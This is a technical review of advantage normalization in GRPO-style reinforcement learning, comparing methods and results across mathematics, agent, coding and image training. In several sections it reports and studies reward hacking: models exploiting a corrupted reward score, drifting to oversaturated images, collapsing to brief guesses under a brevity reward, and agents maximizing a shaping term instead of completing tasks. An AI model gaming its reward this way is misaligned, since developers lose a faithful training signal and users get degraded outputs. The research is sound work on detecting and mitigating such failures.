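A more robust estimate of the group's centre, such as a median, does not help much by itself, because the extreme score still inflates the spread. RoVR-GSPO, the method that Li, Tian and colleagues propose, therefore also limits each response's distance u from the centre, replacing it with

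u / √(1 + (u/κ)²)

Small distances stay almost unchanged, and none can exceed κ. The trainer computes the spread from these limited distances, so one score can no longer inflate it.

One test of the formulas added a large error to one reward in each of 5,000 saved groups of 16 responses. The error was 16 times the standard deviation of all saved rewards and about 110 times the typical spread within a group, so the test was severe. Ordinary normalization kept 3.6% of the contrast among the other responses, and a robust centre alone kept 3.5%. The full method, which also limits the distances, kept 52%. With an error a quarter as large, ordinary normalization kept 14.5% and the full method kept 52.9%.

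In training on mathematics problems, RoVR-GSPO had a higher mean accuracy than GSPO in all 20 combinations of model, reward and benchmark, with three runs each. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the average gain was 4.0 points when a reward model scored the answers and 2.1 points when a rule-based checker did.

Protection against extreme scores explains only part of these gains. RoVR-GSPO also makes the probability ratio ρ less sensitive to a few unusual tokens. In the runs with a reward model, changing only the advantages added 1.0 point, changing only the ratio added 2.2, and making both changes added 4.0. The gain with a checker also suggests that something besides this protection helps, since a checker's scores lie in a fixed range and cannot be extreme in the way the stress test assumed.

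### Small errors in tightly clustered scores

Small errors can also mislead training if the scores in a group are close together. Li and colleagues, who developed the diversity method DARLING, treat each reward as true quality plus noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of two groups. True quality has a standard deviation of 1 in the first group and is the same for every response in the second. If only the group mean is subtracted, advantages in the second group are about a tenth as large as in the first. Dividing by each group's standard deviation makes them equally large, although those in the second group are pure noise.

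In experiments with a reward model, removing the division improved win rates on two tests of general helpfulness. It made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise.

Wang and colleagues call the enlarged differences an "illusory advantage" and argue that they cause reward hacking in image generators. They trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image model, in groups of eight. With the reward model HPSv2, the score kept rising while the images became oversaturated, and quality collapsed around step 160. With a second reward model, UnifiedReward, the images shifted more slowly toward an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2's scores varied less within groups, so the faster failure fits their explanation, though two reward models are a small sample.

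Their remedy, Pref-GRPO, replaces the scores with win rates from a pairwise judge. To separate the form of the reward from the quality of the judge, they also converted UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates:

| Training reward | UniGenBench (following the prompt) | GenEval (objects and their arrangement) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
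| UnifiedReward scores converted to win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Pairwise judge (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 | 70.53 |

The conversion greatly reduced the drift toward dark images, which suggests that the form of the reward matters. But on UniGenBench, the conversion accounts for only 0.70 of the 5.84 points by which Pref-GRPO beat training on UnifiedReward's scores, so most of that gain came from the pairwise judge. Pref-GRPO also tolerated a less reliable judge. When Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the comparisons at random, its UniGenBench score fell only to 67.92.

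The Pref-GRPO paper attributes the method's greater stability to the larger spread of win rates within a group. That explanation is incomplete, because Pref-GRPO still divides by the standard deviation, which removes any difference in spread. If a judge ranks eight images consistently, their advantages always run from −1.53 to 1.53, whether the images differ greatly or hardly at all. Win rates also prevent one image from getting an advantage of 2.65 merely because its score differs slightly from seven near-identical ones. None of the comparisons trains on the original scores without dividing by the standard deviation, which would have tested the explanation directly.

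### Using a second score to judge reliability

*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a second score for each response to decide how much to trust the training score. When the training score exceeds the second score by more than a threshold, the response's weight falls from 1 toward 0. With the settings of the paper's medical experiment, a response gets a weight of about 0.07 if the training judge scores it 0.3 higher than the second judge does.

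The trainer has to apply this weight before normalizing. Suppose seven responses score 0, and the eighth gets a weight of 0.01 because the second scorer does not support its high score. If the trainer normalizes first and then multiplies by the weights, the suspicious response's advantage falls from 2.65 to 0.03, but each of the other seven still gets −0.38, because the faulty score has already raised the mean and spread used to calculate their advantages. STAR-GRPO uses the weights to estimate the centre and spread, then uses them again to shrink the advantages. This limits the magnitude of the suspicious response's advantage to at most 0.01 and that of each other response to at most 0.0014.

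The first of two experiments exploited a vocabulary mismatch to corrupt the score. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model and the reward model that scored it represent tokens with different numbers. The Llama model's token numbers were passed on without translation, so the reward model received different text from what the Llama model had written. Ordinary GRPO raised this corrupted score from −1.9 to 9.6, above the 8.9 of a reference answer, while responses grew to the 2,048-token limit. With STAR-GRPO, the score of the properly translated text rose from 3.1 to 4.9.

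This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the weighting, because STAR-GRPO also trained on the translated score instead of the corrupted one. The average weight stayed between 0.98 and 1, so the better score probably caused most of the difference.

In the second experiment, both methods trained Qwen3-4B on the same reward, a language model's grading of medical answers against a list of criteria. STAR-GRPO also used a second judge, which graded without the list, to set the weights. A third judge, which played no part in training, evaluated the results:

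| | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the training judge | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Score from the independent judge | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Gap between the two | 0.294 | 0.232 |
| Criteria credited only by the training judge | 24.6% | 22.0% |

The independent score rose while the training score fell slightly, as one would expect from less reward hacking. However, the gap between them remained large, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of weighting before normalization from the benefit of using a second judge. The method also cannot detect an error that raises both scores equally, and Tian and colleagues prove that no test based on the difference between the scores can.

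### Advantages with the wrong sign

An error matters most when it changes the sign of an advantage, because training then reinforces a response it should discourage or discourages one it should reinforce. Dividing by a positive number never changes a sign, so for a given group of scores, the same sign errors occur with or without the division.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied such errors in models trained with mean subtraction alone. They used a larger reward model, or GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger trained models, as a proxy for true human preferences. As a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained to write summaries, the share of advantages with the wrong sign grew. The training reward kept rising while the larger reward model's scores for the summaries collapsed, which shows that reward hacking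 can occur without dividing by the group's standard deviation.

Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily each sign could flip. Most reward models compute a score as a weighted sum of features of the response. Ono and colleagues calculate the smallest change in those weights that would reverse the sign of response j's advantage:

Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / (distance between the response's features and the group's average features)

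They then multiply the advantage by 1 − ε/Δⱼ, where ε is the assumed size of the reward model's error. A response with unusual features and a score close to the group's mean has a small Δⱼ, so its advantage shrinks or changes sign. For example, if Δⱼ is 0.1, an ε of 0.05 halves the advantage and an ε of 0.15 multiplies it by −0.5.

The table gives the percentage of responses that the stand-in judge preferred to a human-written or reference response:

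| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | Mean subtraction | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 |

Training with mean subtraction made both models worse at following instructions. SignCert-PO did better in five of the six settings. Its largest gain was for the smallest model, which also had the smallest reward model. The win rates may be somewhat inflated for every trained method, because Ono and colleagues tuned each method on the same win rate that they report.

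SignCert-PO did not prevent a collapse either when the KL penalty was very weak, so other safeguards still matter. Larger groups did not help mean subtraction, whose win rate on the first task was 26.2% with groups of four and 23.2% with groups of 16.

Ono and colleagues also acknowledge that a large error in one response's score can shift the group mean and flip the signs of other responses' learning signals. In the group with correct scores of 1 to 7, an error that raises the eighth score from 4 to 20 raises the mean from 4 to 6. The response with a score of 5 was above the mean before the error and is now below it, although its own score is correct. Checking the reliability of that score would not reveal why the sign flipped.

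### The claim that normalization prevents reward hacking

In *ERPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) claim the opposite, that normalization within the group "prevents reward hacking". Their method gives each token its own advantage, with more weight on tokens where the model is uncertain, and then normalizes over all tokens in the group. They observe in their proof that the advantages sum to zero and have a variance of one. A model that inflates one token's advantage must therefore lower others by the same total, so it cannot obtain an unlimited advantage overall.

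Both properties hold and offer some protection. A faulty score of 1,000 in the group of eight gets an advantage of 2.65 with dividing by the standard deviation and 871.5 without it. The limit on the advantage is looser when the trainer normalizes over tokens or pools an agent's steps. With token normalization, the limit is about 63 for eight responses of 500 tokens each.

But neither property depends on which response is better. If a scorer reversed the sign of every reward, the advantages would still sum to zero and have a variance of one, and training would reinforce the worst responses. Limiting the size of each update also doesn't limit the cumulative effect of many updates, especially since dividing by the standard deviation rescales even small reward differences to unit variance each time.

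The experiments on reward hacking also contradict the claim. The model that produced oversaturated images was trained with this normalization, and so were the agents that learned to maximize a shaping term and stopped completing tasks. The advantages in Ono and colleagues' mean-subtraction runs also summed to zero within each group.

ERPO itself has a more relevant safeguard. Before the final normalization, a token that the model has become more confident about than its reference copy gets a bonus in a correct answer and a penalty in a wrong one. This ties the token-level signal to the checker's score, so the safeguard's usefulness depends on the checker being right. Yu, Li and colleagues evaluated ERPO on mathematics problems with checkable answers, where it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 19.4% to 20.7%. Because the checker was reliable, this result does not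 show whether normalization protects a model from a faulty one.

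## Training comparisons of the proposed fixes

Researchers have proposed three main alternatives to dividing by the group's standard deviation: skipping the division, dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and normalizing each reward separately before adding them up. On mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, the first two usually score within a few points of GRPO by the end of training. The differences are larger when agents act over many steps or when training combines several rewards. With several rewards, reward design often matters more than normalization. Some other fixes change parts of the method other than this division. For example, HA-DW uses difficulty weights, and Team-GRPO credits a response for its effect on the other responses in its group.

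### Leaving out the division

Without the division, the advantage is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards

The spread of the group no longer affects the size of the update. The group mean still affects it in any single step, although for ordinary rewards this effect averages out. The update now also depends on the units of the reward, because scores from 0 to 100 produce advantages a hundred times as large as scores from 0 to 1.

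Chu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *GPG*, tested this change on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with right-or-wrong rewards. Their method, Group Policy Gradient (GPG), drops clipping, the KL penalty and the reference copy, and averages the loss over tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, and separately for the two smallest:

| Method | Average | 2024 AIME (30 questions) | AMC (40 questions) |
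|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.7 | 16.7 | 62.5 |
| Dr. GRPO, from its released code | 43.7 | 26.7 | 50.0 |
| GPG, mean subtraction alone | 43.9 | 23.3 | 52.5 |
| GPG with standard-deviation division | 45.3 | 23.3 | 60.0 |
| GPG, mean subtraction, rescaled for unanimous groups | 47.8 | 30.0 | 62.5 |

Chu and colleagues conclude that removing the division brings no clear gain in accuracy, and they found none for Dr. GRPO either. They say this is the opposite of what the Dr. GRPO paper observed, but the main result of that paper's runs was shorter answers at about the same accuracy.

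Within GPG, adding the division to mean subtraction raised the average score by 1.4 points. The entire gap comes from AMC, where three more correct answers out of 40 raise the five-benchmark average by 1.5 points.

The method in the last row multiplies each batch's update by B/(B − M), where B is the number of examples in the batch and M is the number that belong to unanimous groups. The factor ranged from 1.5 to 4.0 during training. It is the same for every response in a batch, but it makes a response's learning signal depend on how many other prompts produced unanimous groups. The average score rose by 3.9 points. Six more correct answers on AIME and AMC account for 3.3 of those points, so a second run could easily give a different result.

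The case for dropping the division is stronger with graded rewards, because the division hides how much the responses differ. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) subtracts the mean and multiplies by 6 instead. The reward rose faster and peaked higher than with the division. But multiplying by 6 is the same as dividing every group by about 0.17, so the two runs may also have differed in overall step size.

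### Batch-wide normalization

A common version of batch-wide normalization keeps the group mean as the baseline and divides by the standard deviation of the mean-subtracted rewards in the whole batch:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / σ_batch

A response's advantage no longer depends on the spread of its own group, but it does depend on the model's answers to other prompts. For example, if every group in the batch is evenly split between correct and incorrect answers, σ_batch is 0.5 and a correct answer has an advantage of 1. If nine groups in ten are unanimous and the rest are evenly split, σ_batch falls to 0.16 and the advantage of a correct answer in an evenly split group rises to 3.2.

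All responses in the batch share this factor, so it changes the length of the step but not the prompts' relative weights. In a large batch, a single response hardly affects σ_batch, and the expected update again follows the plain success rate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that these statistics are noisy when computed on small minibatches.

Other trainers divide by the spread of the raw rewards. If half of the unanimous groups in the example are all correct and half are all wrong, that spread is still 0.5, so the answer's advantage stays at 1 instead of rising to 3.2. Two trainers that both use "batch-wide normalization" can therefore take steps of very different sizes.

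With graded rewards, batch-wide normalization keeps small score differences from producing large advantages. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that a response's group-normalized advantage equals its batch-normalized advantage multiplied by σ_batch/σ_group. Suppose seven responses in a group of eight have equal scores and the eighth scores 0.01 higher. The eighth gets an advantage of 2.65 with GRPO, but only 0.03 with batch-wide normalization if σ_batch is 0.3. This matters for the paper's recommender models because their rewards are estimated from a limited number of people, so small differences may be estimation error.

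### REINFORCE++ and its bias proof

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes two methods that normalize across the whole batch. Plain REINFORCE++ subtracts the batch mean, so it can work with one response per prompt. REINFORCE++ with baseline, the variant for complex reasoning, subtracts the group mean first, as in the formula above.

They justify the change with a proof that GRPO's advantage estimator is biased. The proof considers one prompt whose rewards follow a normal distribution. Each reward is θ + e, where θ is the prompt's expected reward and e is the response's true advantage. In a group of G, the average GRPO advantage of a response with true advantage e is

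(1 − 1/G) · e · g(e)

where g(e) is the average of 1/σ over groups that contain that response. An unusually high or low reward widens the group's spread, so g(e) is smaller for extreme responses than for ordinary ones. GRPO therefore compresses large advantages, and no constant factor can undo this.

The proof concerns the advantage estimate, not what the model learns. Since g(e) is positive, the average advantage always has the right sign. The proof considers only a single prompt, so it cannot address how easy and hard prompts are weighted. It also excludes right-or-wrong rewards, for which the division changes a prompt's weight but not the average direction of its update.

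By the same standard, plain REINFORCE++ is biased at any batch size. It subtracts the batch's mean reward instead of θ, so its advantage estimates are too high for every response to an easy prompt and too low for every response to a hard one. Like any baseline that ignores the prompt, the batch mean adds noise but leaves the expected gradient correct. An estimator can therefore be biased on individual advantages and still train toward the right objective.

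Hu, Liu and colleagues compared their methods with GRPO on several tasks:

| Task | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, Llama-3-8B (Arena-Hard score) | 46.8 | 46.7 |
| Knights and Knaves logic puzzles, average | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| Trained on MATH: 2024 AIME | 19.0 | 21.0 |
| Trained on MATH: MATH-500 | 73.0 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics with Python tools, 7B model, average of five competitions | 22.6 | 24.1 |

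The last row is for the variant with a group baseline, and the other rows are for plain REINFORCE++. None of the comparisons isolates the effect of the choice of spread, because plain REINFORCE++ also changes the baseline and the variant also changes the formula for the KL penalty. The chat result is still useful for comparing how much sampling the methods need, since REINFORCE++ used one response per prompt and GRPO used four.

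Another experiment trained models on only the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME. GRPO reached 95.0% on those questions and REINFORCE++ reached 71.0%. On the 2025 AIME, GRPO solved 0.0% of questions in a single attempt and 0.4% within 16 attempts, while REINFORCE++ solved 2.5% in a single attempt and 40.0% within 16. The contrast suggests that GRPO memorized the training questions. The REINFORCE++ figures are odd, however, because a single-attempt rate of 2.5% allows at most 40% within 16 attempts, and only if the model never solved any question more than once.

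### Group-level against batch-level spread on mathematics problems

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* compared normalization methods in one training framework. The main runs used Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, with 128 prompts per batch and eight responses per prompt. Training sets ranged from easy problems from GSM8K and the lowest level of MATH to hard ones from DeepMath.

With rewards of 0 and 1, normalizing by the group's mean and spread gave steadier training and higher final accuracy than normalizing by the batch's. The batch version sometimes made training collapse, but it worked well again with rewards of −1 and 1. The paper attributes the recovery to the larger reward scale, but subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread gives the same advantages for both pairs of rewards. Either another part of the training depended on the raw rewards, or the runs differed by chance. The shaded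 bands in the paper's plots show fluctuation along a training curve, so they can't show which explanation is right.

Another test removed the standard deviation from batch-level normalization. Training became more stable and accurate on easy problems but changed little on hard ones. The paper explains that on easy problems the standard deviation becomes tiny and inflates the advantages. For example, if 99% of all answers in a batch are correct, the batch's standard deviation is 0.1, and a wrong answer gets an advantage of about −10. Within a mixed group of eight with right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is always at least 0.33, which prevents such large advantages.

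The best combination in the paper subtracted the group's mean reward and divided by the batch's standard deviation. It beat dividing by the group's standard deviation at both model sizes, on easy and hard problems. Adding token-level averaging to this combination gave Lite PPO, which outperformed GRPO and DAPO in the paper's experiments.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the same comparison with far more computation. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with 48 prompts per batch and 16 responses per prompt. For each method, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rate on held-out problems as a function of computing time, to estimate the maximum success rate and how quickly the method approaches it.

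In runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, dividing by the group's spread, dividing by the batch's spread and not dividing at all performed similarly. Khatri and colleagues chose the batch's spread for their final recipe, ScaleRL, because it was marginally better and, in their view, theoretically sound. They then changed one component of ScaleRL at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Returning to the group's spread kept the ceiling within 0.02 of ScaleRL's, the error margin they had estimated from three identical runs. By contrast, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision had raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in the earlier runs.

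The REINFORCE++ paper cites the ScaleRL study as confirmation that batch-wide normalization is slightly superior. The evidence is more consistent with no measurable difference in final performance. ScaleRL also drops unanimous groups and permanently removes any prompt the model has solved at least 90% of the time. These rules narrow the range of prompt difficulty, which limits how much the choice of spread can matter. None of the longest runs omitted the division by the spread.

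### A large gap in agent training

*SeeUPO* (2026) found a much larger effect when training agents that act over several turns. It tested them on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, and on the function-calling benchmark BFCL v4:

| Success rate (%) | AppWorld | BFCL v4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtraction alone | 39.9 | 54.3 | 47.1 |
| Group's standard deviation | 62.4 | 58.2 | 60.3 |
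| Batch's standard deviation | 63.6 | 58.0 | 60.8 |

Mean subtraction alone and batch-wide normalization give prompts essentially the same relative weights within a batch and differ mainly in the overall size of the update, yet their averages are nearly 14 points apart. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives prompts different relative weights than dividing by the batch's, but the averages differ by only 0.5 points. Most of the benefit of dividing in this experiment therefore seems to come from the size of the update, so a different learning rate might also have provided it.

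### GDPO and the loss of detail in summed rewards

People who train with several rewards usually add them up before normalizing. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that this discards information. For example, a group might have two responses, each scored 0 or 1 for correctness and 0 or 1 for format. If the first response earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the second earns both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −1 and 1 in either case. Without dividing by the group's standard deviation, the advantages are −0.5 and 0.5 in the first case and −1 and 1 in the second.

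Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalizes each reward within the group and then adds the results, with a weight w for each reward:

Aᵢ = w₁ · (r₁ᵢ − mean of r₁)/σ₁ + w₂ · (r₂ᵢ − mean of r₂)/σ₂ + …

A final batch-wide normalization keeps the advantages from growing with the number of rewards. Before this step, with equal weights, a group with reward totals of 0 and 1 gets advantages of −1 and 1, and a group with totals of 0 and 2 gets −2 and 2.

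GDPO can also separate responses with equal totals. In the following group of eight, one response is correct but lacks the format, four have the format but are wrong, and three earn neither reward:

| Response | Total reward | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, without the format | 1 | 0.77 | 1.65 |
| Wrong, with the format | 1 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Neither | 0 | −1.29 | −1.38 |

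GDPO favours the correct response here because fewer responses in this group are correct than have the format. But if four of the eight responses are correct and seven have the format, a correct response without the format gets −1.65, while a wrong one with the format gets −0.62. GDPO thus removes one dependence on the group but creates another, because the relative weight of the rewards now varies with how many responses in the group earned each one.

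Liu, Dong and colleagues support GDPO by counting how many distinct advantage values each method can produce. A higher count does not show that the values are more accurate, since adding random noise would also raise it. In one example, they mistakenly say that GDPO gives nonzero advantages when three responses have correctness rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and format rewards of 0, 0 and 1. The two sets of normalized rewards are opposites, so they sum to zero for every response.

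GDPO has the practical advantage of applying reward weights after normalizing within the group. A small weight on a brevity reward therefore stays small relative to the other rewards, even in a group where every response fails. GRPO would cancel the weight in such a group because it normalizes after weighting.

### GDPO's training results

The first experiment trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models to call software tools, with five runs per method and four responses per prompt. The reward for correct calls ranged from −3 to 3 and the reward for format was 0 or 1. The table gives results on BFCL v3:

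| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, mean subtraction alone | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Without GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, the model never learned the format, probably because the reward for correct calls has a range six times as wide as the format reward's and dominated the updates. When the calls in a group are about equally good, the division turns differences in format into full-size advantages. The same amplification made models collapse under a brevity penalty, but it helped here because the developers wanted the format.

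In the second experiment, models solved mathematics problems and earned an extra reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. GDPO kept more answers within the limit than GRPO in all 15 combinations of three models and five benchmarks. Its accuracy was higher in ten combinations, equal in one and lower in four. On AIME, GDPO scored 2.3 to 6.3 points above GRPO, but all three models scored lower than before training.

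Training the 7-billion-parameter model with GDPO and the original length reward lowered its AIME accuracy from 55.4% to 53.1%. When the length reward was given only for correct answers, GDPO training raised accuracy to 57.7% instead. With GRPO, accuracy after training was 50.2% with the original length reward and 53.3% with the restricted one. Cutting the weight of the original length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on answer length.

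On programming problems with two rewards, GDPO's test pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's across four benchmarks. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, pass rates were about equal, but GDPO produced fewer faulty programs and fewer overlong answers.

In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) applied GDPO to image captioning, with graded rewards for precision, coverage and language, and reported better results than with GRPO. They also proved that GRPO cannot distinguish reward combinations with the same total, which is a flaw only if the total does not reflect what the designer wants.

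*What Broke & Why* reports that all four of its GDPO variants, one of which had five rewards, did worse than a baseline that gave extra rewards only for correct answers. The guide attributes this to treating every reward equally, which diluted the signal for correctness. The evidence is limited because one variant crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory.

### CorrGRPO's refinement

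Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the summed reward but change the divisor. The variance of a sum equals the sum of all the covariances between its parts, so GRPO's divisor depends mostly on the reward with the widest range. In their example with three rewards, one reward's variance makes up 91% of the total. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations, which do not depend on scale:

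Aᵢ = (total reward of response i − mean total) / √(sum of all pairwise correlations)

The sum includes each reward's correlation with itself, which is 1 if the reward varies within the group and 0 if it does not. With two rewards, the divisor is 2 if they are perfectly correlated and 1.41 if they are uncorrelated.

All responses in a group share this divisor, so CorrGRPO, unlike GDPO, cannot separate responses with equal total rewards. The divisor changes how much weight each group gets. If only one reward varies within a group, the divisor is 1 and the method only subtracts the group mean. A small brevity term therefore stays small in a group where every response fails.

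The formula produces enormous advantages when two rewards with different weights are perfectly opposed within a group. Their correlations sum to 0, which leaves only the small constant that prevents division by zero, but the rewards do not cancel in the total because their weights differ. In a group of two, this would happen whenever one response earned only the first reward and the other earned only the second. It is much less likely with many rewards and larger groups.

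Hu, Jing and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5-Coder models with seven rewards, including rewards for passing all tests, running without errors and speed. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on four programming benchmarks:

| Model size | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 28.1 |
| 1.5B | 32.5 | 35.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| 3B | 41.9 | 43.3 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
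| 7B | 47.6 | 47.3 | 48.9 | 51.5 |

CorrGRPO did best at every model size, and GDPO was clearly ahead of GRPO only at 7 billion parameters. The table has no row for mean subtraction alone. Since CorrGRPO also stops dividing by the spread of the total reward, its gains may come from that change rather than from the correlations.

### When an easier reward displaces correctness

Changing the normalization does not help if the summed reward favours the wrong behaviour. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with a model that can either guess briefly or reason at length. In one setting, a brief guess always earns the brevity reward and is correct 10% of the time, for an average total of 1.10. Reasoning is correct 91% of the time and earns the brevity reward 10% of the time, for an average total of 1.01. The paper proves that if the brevity reward is easier to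 earn and both rewards count equally, the average GRPO update leads to guessing from any starting point. An exact policy gradient also leads to guessing, so the problem does not come from comparing responses within a group.

They trained Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems with a reward for correctness and another for answers under 200 tokens. The table gives the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts and the average answer length:

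| Training method | 1.7B, solved | 1.7B, tokens | 4B, solved | 4B, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.0% | 479 | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness reward only | 48.1% | 328 | 63.4% | 310 |
| Both rewards, GRPO | 13.8% | 9 | 22.0% | 9 |
| Both rewards, mean subtraction alone | 17.4% | 29 | 21.2% | 9 |
| Both rewards, each normalized separately | 15.1% | 9 | 21.7% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if correct (TAG) | 45.3% | 220 | 58.1% | 175 |

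The fifth row used MO-GRPO, which resembles GDPO without the batch-wide step. With all three ways of normalizing the two rewards, the model ended up guessing without reasoning. The length limits probably explain the difference from GDPO's better results, because a model can still reason within 4,000 tokens but often can't within 200.

The method in the last row, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), is a form of correct-only shaping that gives a reward of 1 to correct brief answers, 0.5 to correct long answers and 0 to wrong answers. The reward for long correct answers is essential, because when Li, Woo and colleagues rewarded only answers that were both correct and brief, the models also collapsed to nine-token guesses.

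Weighting correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1 also failed to prevent the collapse, even though it gives reasoning the higher total in the example above (0.83 against 0.19). The weighting did not help because, when every response in a group is incorrect, only the brevity reward differs between them, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the 0.1 weight. The experiments did not test these weights with mean subtraction alone, which would avoid this cancellation.

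### Why accuracy often changes so little

Many of these comparisons show almost no difference in accuracy, even though theory predicts that removing the division changes the training objective. One reason is that mixed groups have similar spreads, as Ge and colleagues argued for groups of eight. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) makes the same point for groups of up to 16, where the division changes the relative weight of two mixed groups by at most a factor of about two.

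The same paper compared GRPO with and without the division on simulated control tasks. Mean scores differed by at most 0.003 in every setting except the shorter-horizon version of Pendulum, a balancing task. In two of the tasks, the standard deviations of nearly all groups were within a factor of three of one another. In the shorter-horizon Pendulum task, the division gave starting positions with hardly any variation in outcome as much weight as those from which the policy could learn the most, and GRPO with the division scored lower. A wide range of prompt difficulty should have a similar effect in language models.

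AdamW also hides part of the change because it cancels shared rescaling. Like Adam, it divides a running average of the gradient by a running measure of the gradient's size plus a small constant ε. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) confirmed in forecasting models that Adam cancels a common scale but not the relative weights of different data sources. AdamW should therefore hide the change in step size but not the extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts.

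The cancellation fails when gradients are tiny. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026), which studies a related method of learning from preferences, calculates that Adam's step is half its usual size when the measured gradient size equals ε. Khatri and colleagues set ε to 10⁻¹⁵ to avoid this, which may be partly why the versions with and without the division performed similarly. Adam also adjusts slowly, so it cannot cancel a scale that jumps from batch to batch.

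Few studies retune the learning rate for each method. Chu and colleagues kept GRPO's settings for GPG even though they considered them unsuitable. Without retuning, a method can perform worse because its updates are too small or too large, as may have happened to mean subtraction in the agent experiments. Two methods can also look equal because neither is well tuned.

Random variation between runs is often as large as the expected effect of a fix. Two runs of the same variant in Hou's experiments differed by 0.2 to 1.8 points, and even the 16,000-GPU-hour runs have an error margin of 2 points. A difference of a point or two between single runs therefore doesn't show that one fix is better than another.

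Model size alone does not explain the pattern. Ge and colleagues found that the division helped at 1.5 billion parameters but not at 7 billion, though the training data also differed. CorrGRPO led GRPO by 2.1, 0.8, 2.3 and 4.2 points, from the smallest model to the largest, on the same data.

Accuracy can also miss a change in the training objective. In Gao and colleagues' test with four lettered options and a diversity bonus, adding the division to mean subtraction lowered the probability of the best option from 87.8% to 69.5% in groups of four and from 79.7% to 71.7% in groups of eight. Both results with the division were within a percentage point of the theoretical prediction. The best option remained the most likely in every case, so a benchmark that checks only the model's top answer would have shown no difference.

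## What published training recipes and software defaults show

DeepSeek introduced GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation in 2024 and published a version of GRPO without it in December 2025. TRL and Unsloth, two libraries for training language models, still divide by default. DeepSeek's later version shows that subtracting the group's mean without dividing can work in a very large training run. It doesn't show that removing the division improved the model, because DeepSeek also changed several other parts of the recipe.

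### DeepSeek's change of formula

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a model with 671 billion parameters, gives the advantage as the response's reward minus the group's mean reward.

DeepSeek still calls the method GRPO. It presents the formula as a review of the standard objective and does not explain there why the formula omits division by the standard deviation. Readers can therefore no longer tell from the name GRPO alone whether a developer's trainer included that division.

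The table compares this recipe with earlier ones. The group sizes for DAPO and Dr. GRPO come from Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a collection of settings for reproducing published methods in TRL. The last column uses the earlier formula for right-or-wrong rewards to show how much a prompt with a success rate near 0 or 1 can count relative to one with a success rate of one half, ignoring clipping and division by length.

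| Recipe | Date | Divides by the group's standard deviation | Responses per prompt | Largest relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | February 2024 | Yes | 64 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Yes | 16 | 2.0 |
| DAPO | March 2025 | Yes | 16 | 2.0 |
| Dr. GRPO | March 2025 | No | 8 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | No | Not given with the formula | 1.0 |

By moving from 64 responses to 16, DeepSeek had already halved the largest possible difficulty weight before it dropped the division.

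Clipping also had little effect under the DeepSeek-R1 settings. Hugging Face quotes a clip range ε of 10, which allows probability ratios between −9 and 11. A ratio of two probabilities cannot be negative, so the lower limit never applies. The upper limit applies only when a token in a positively scored response has become more than 11 times as likely as when the model sampled it.

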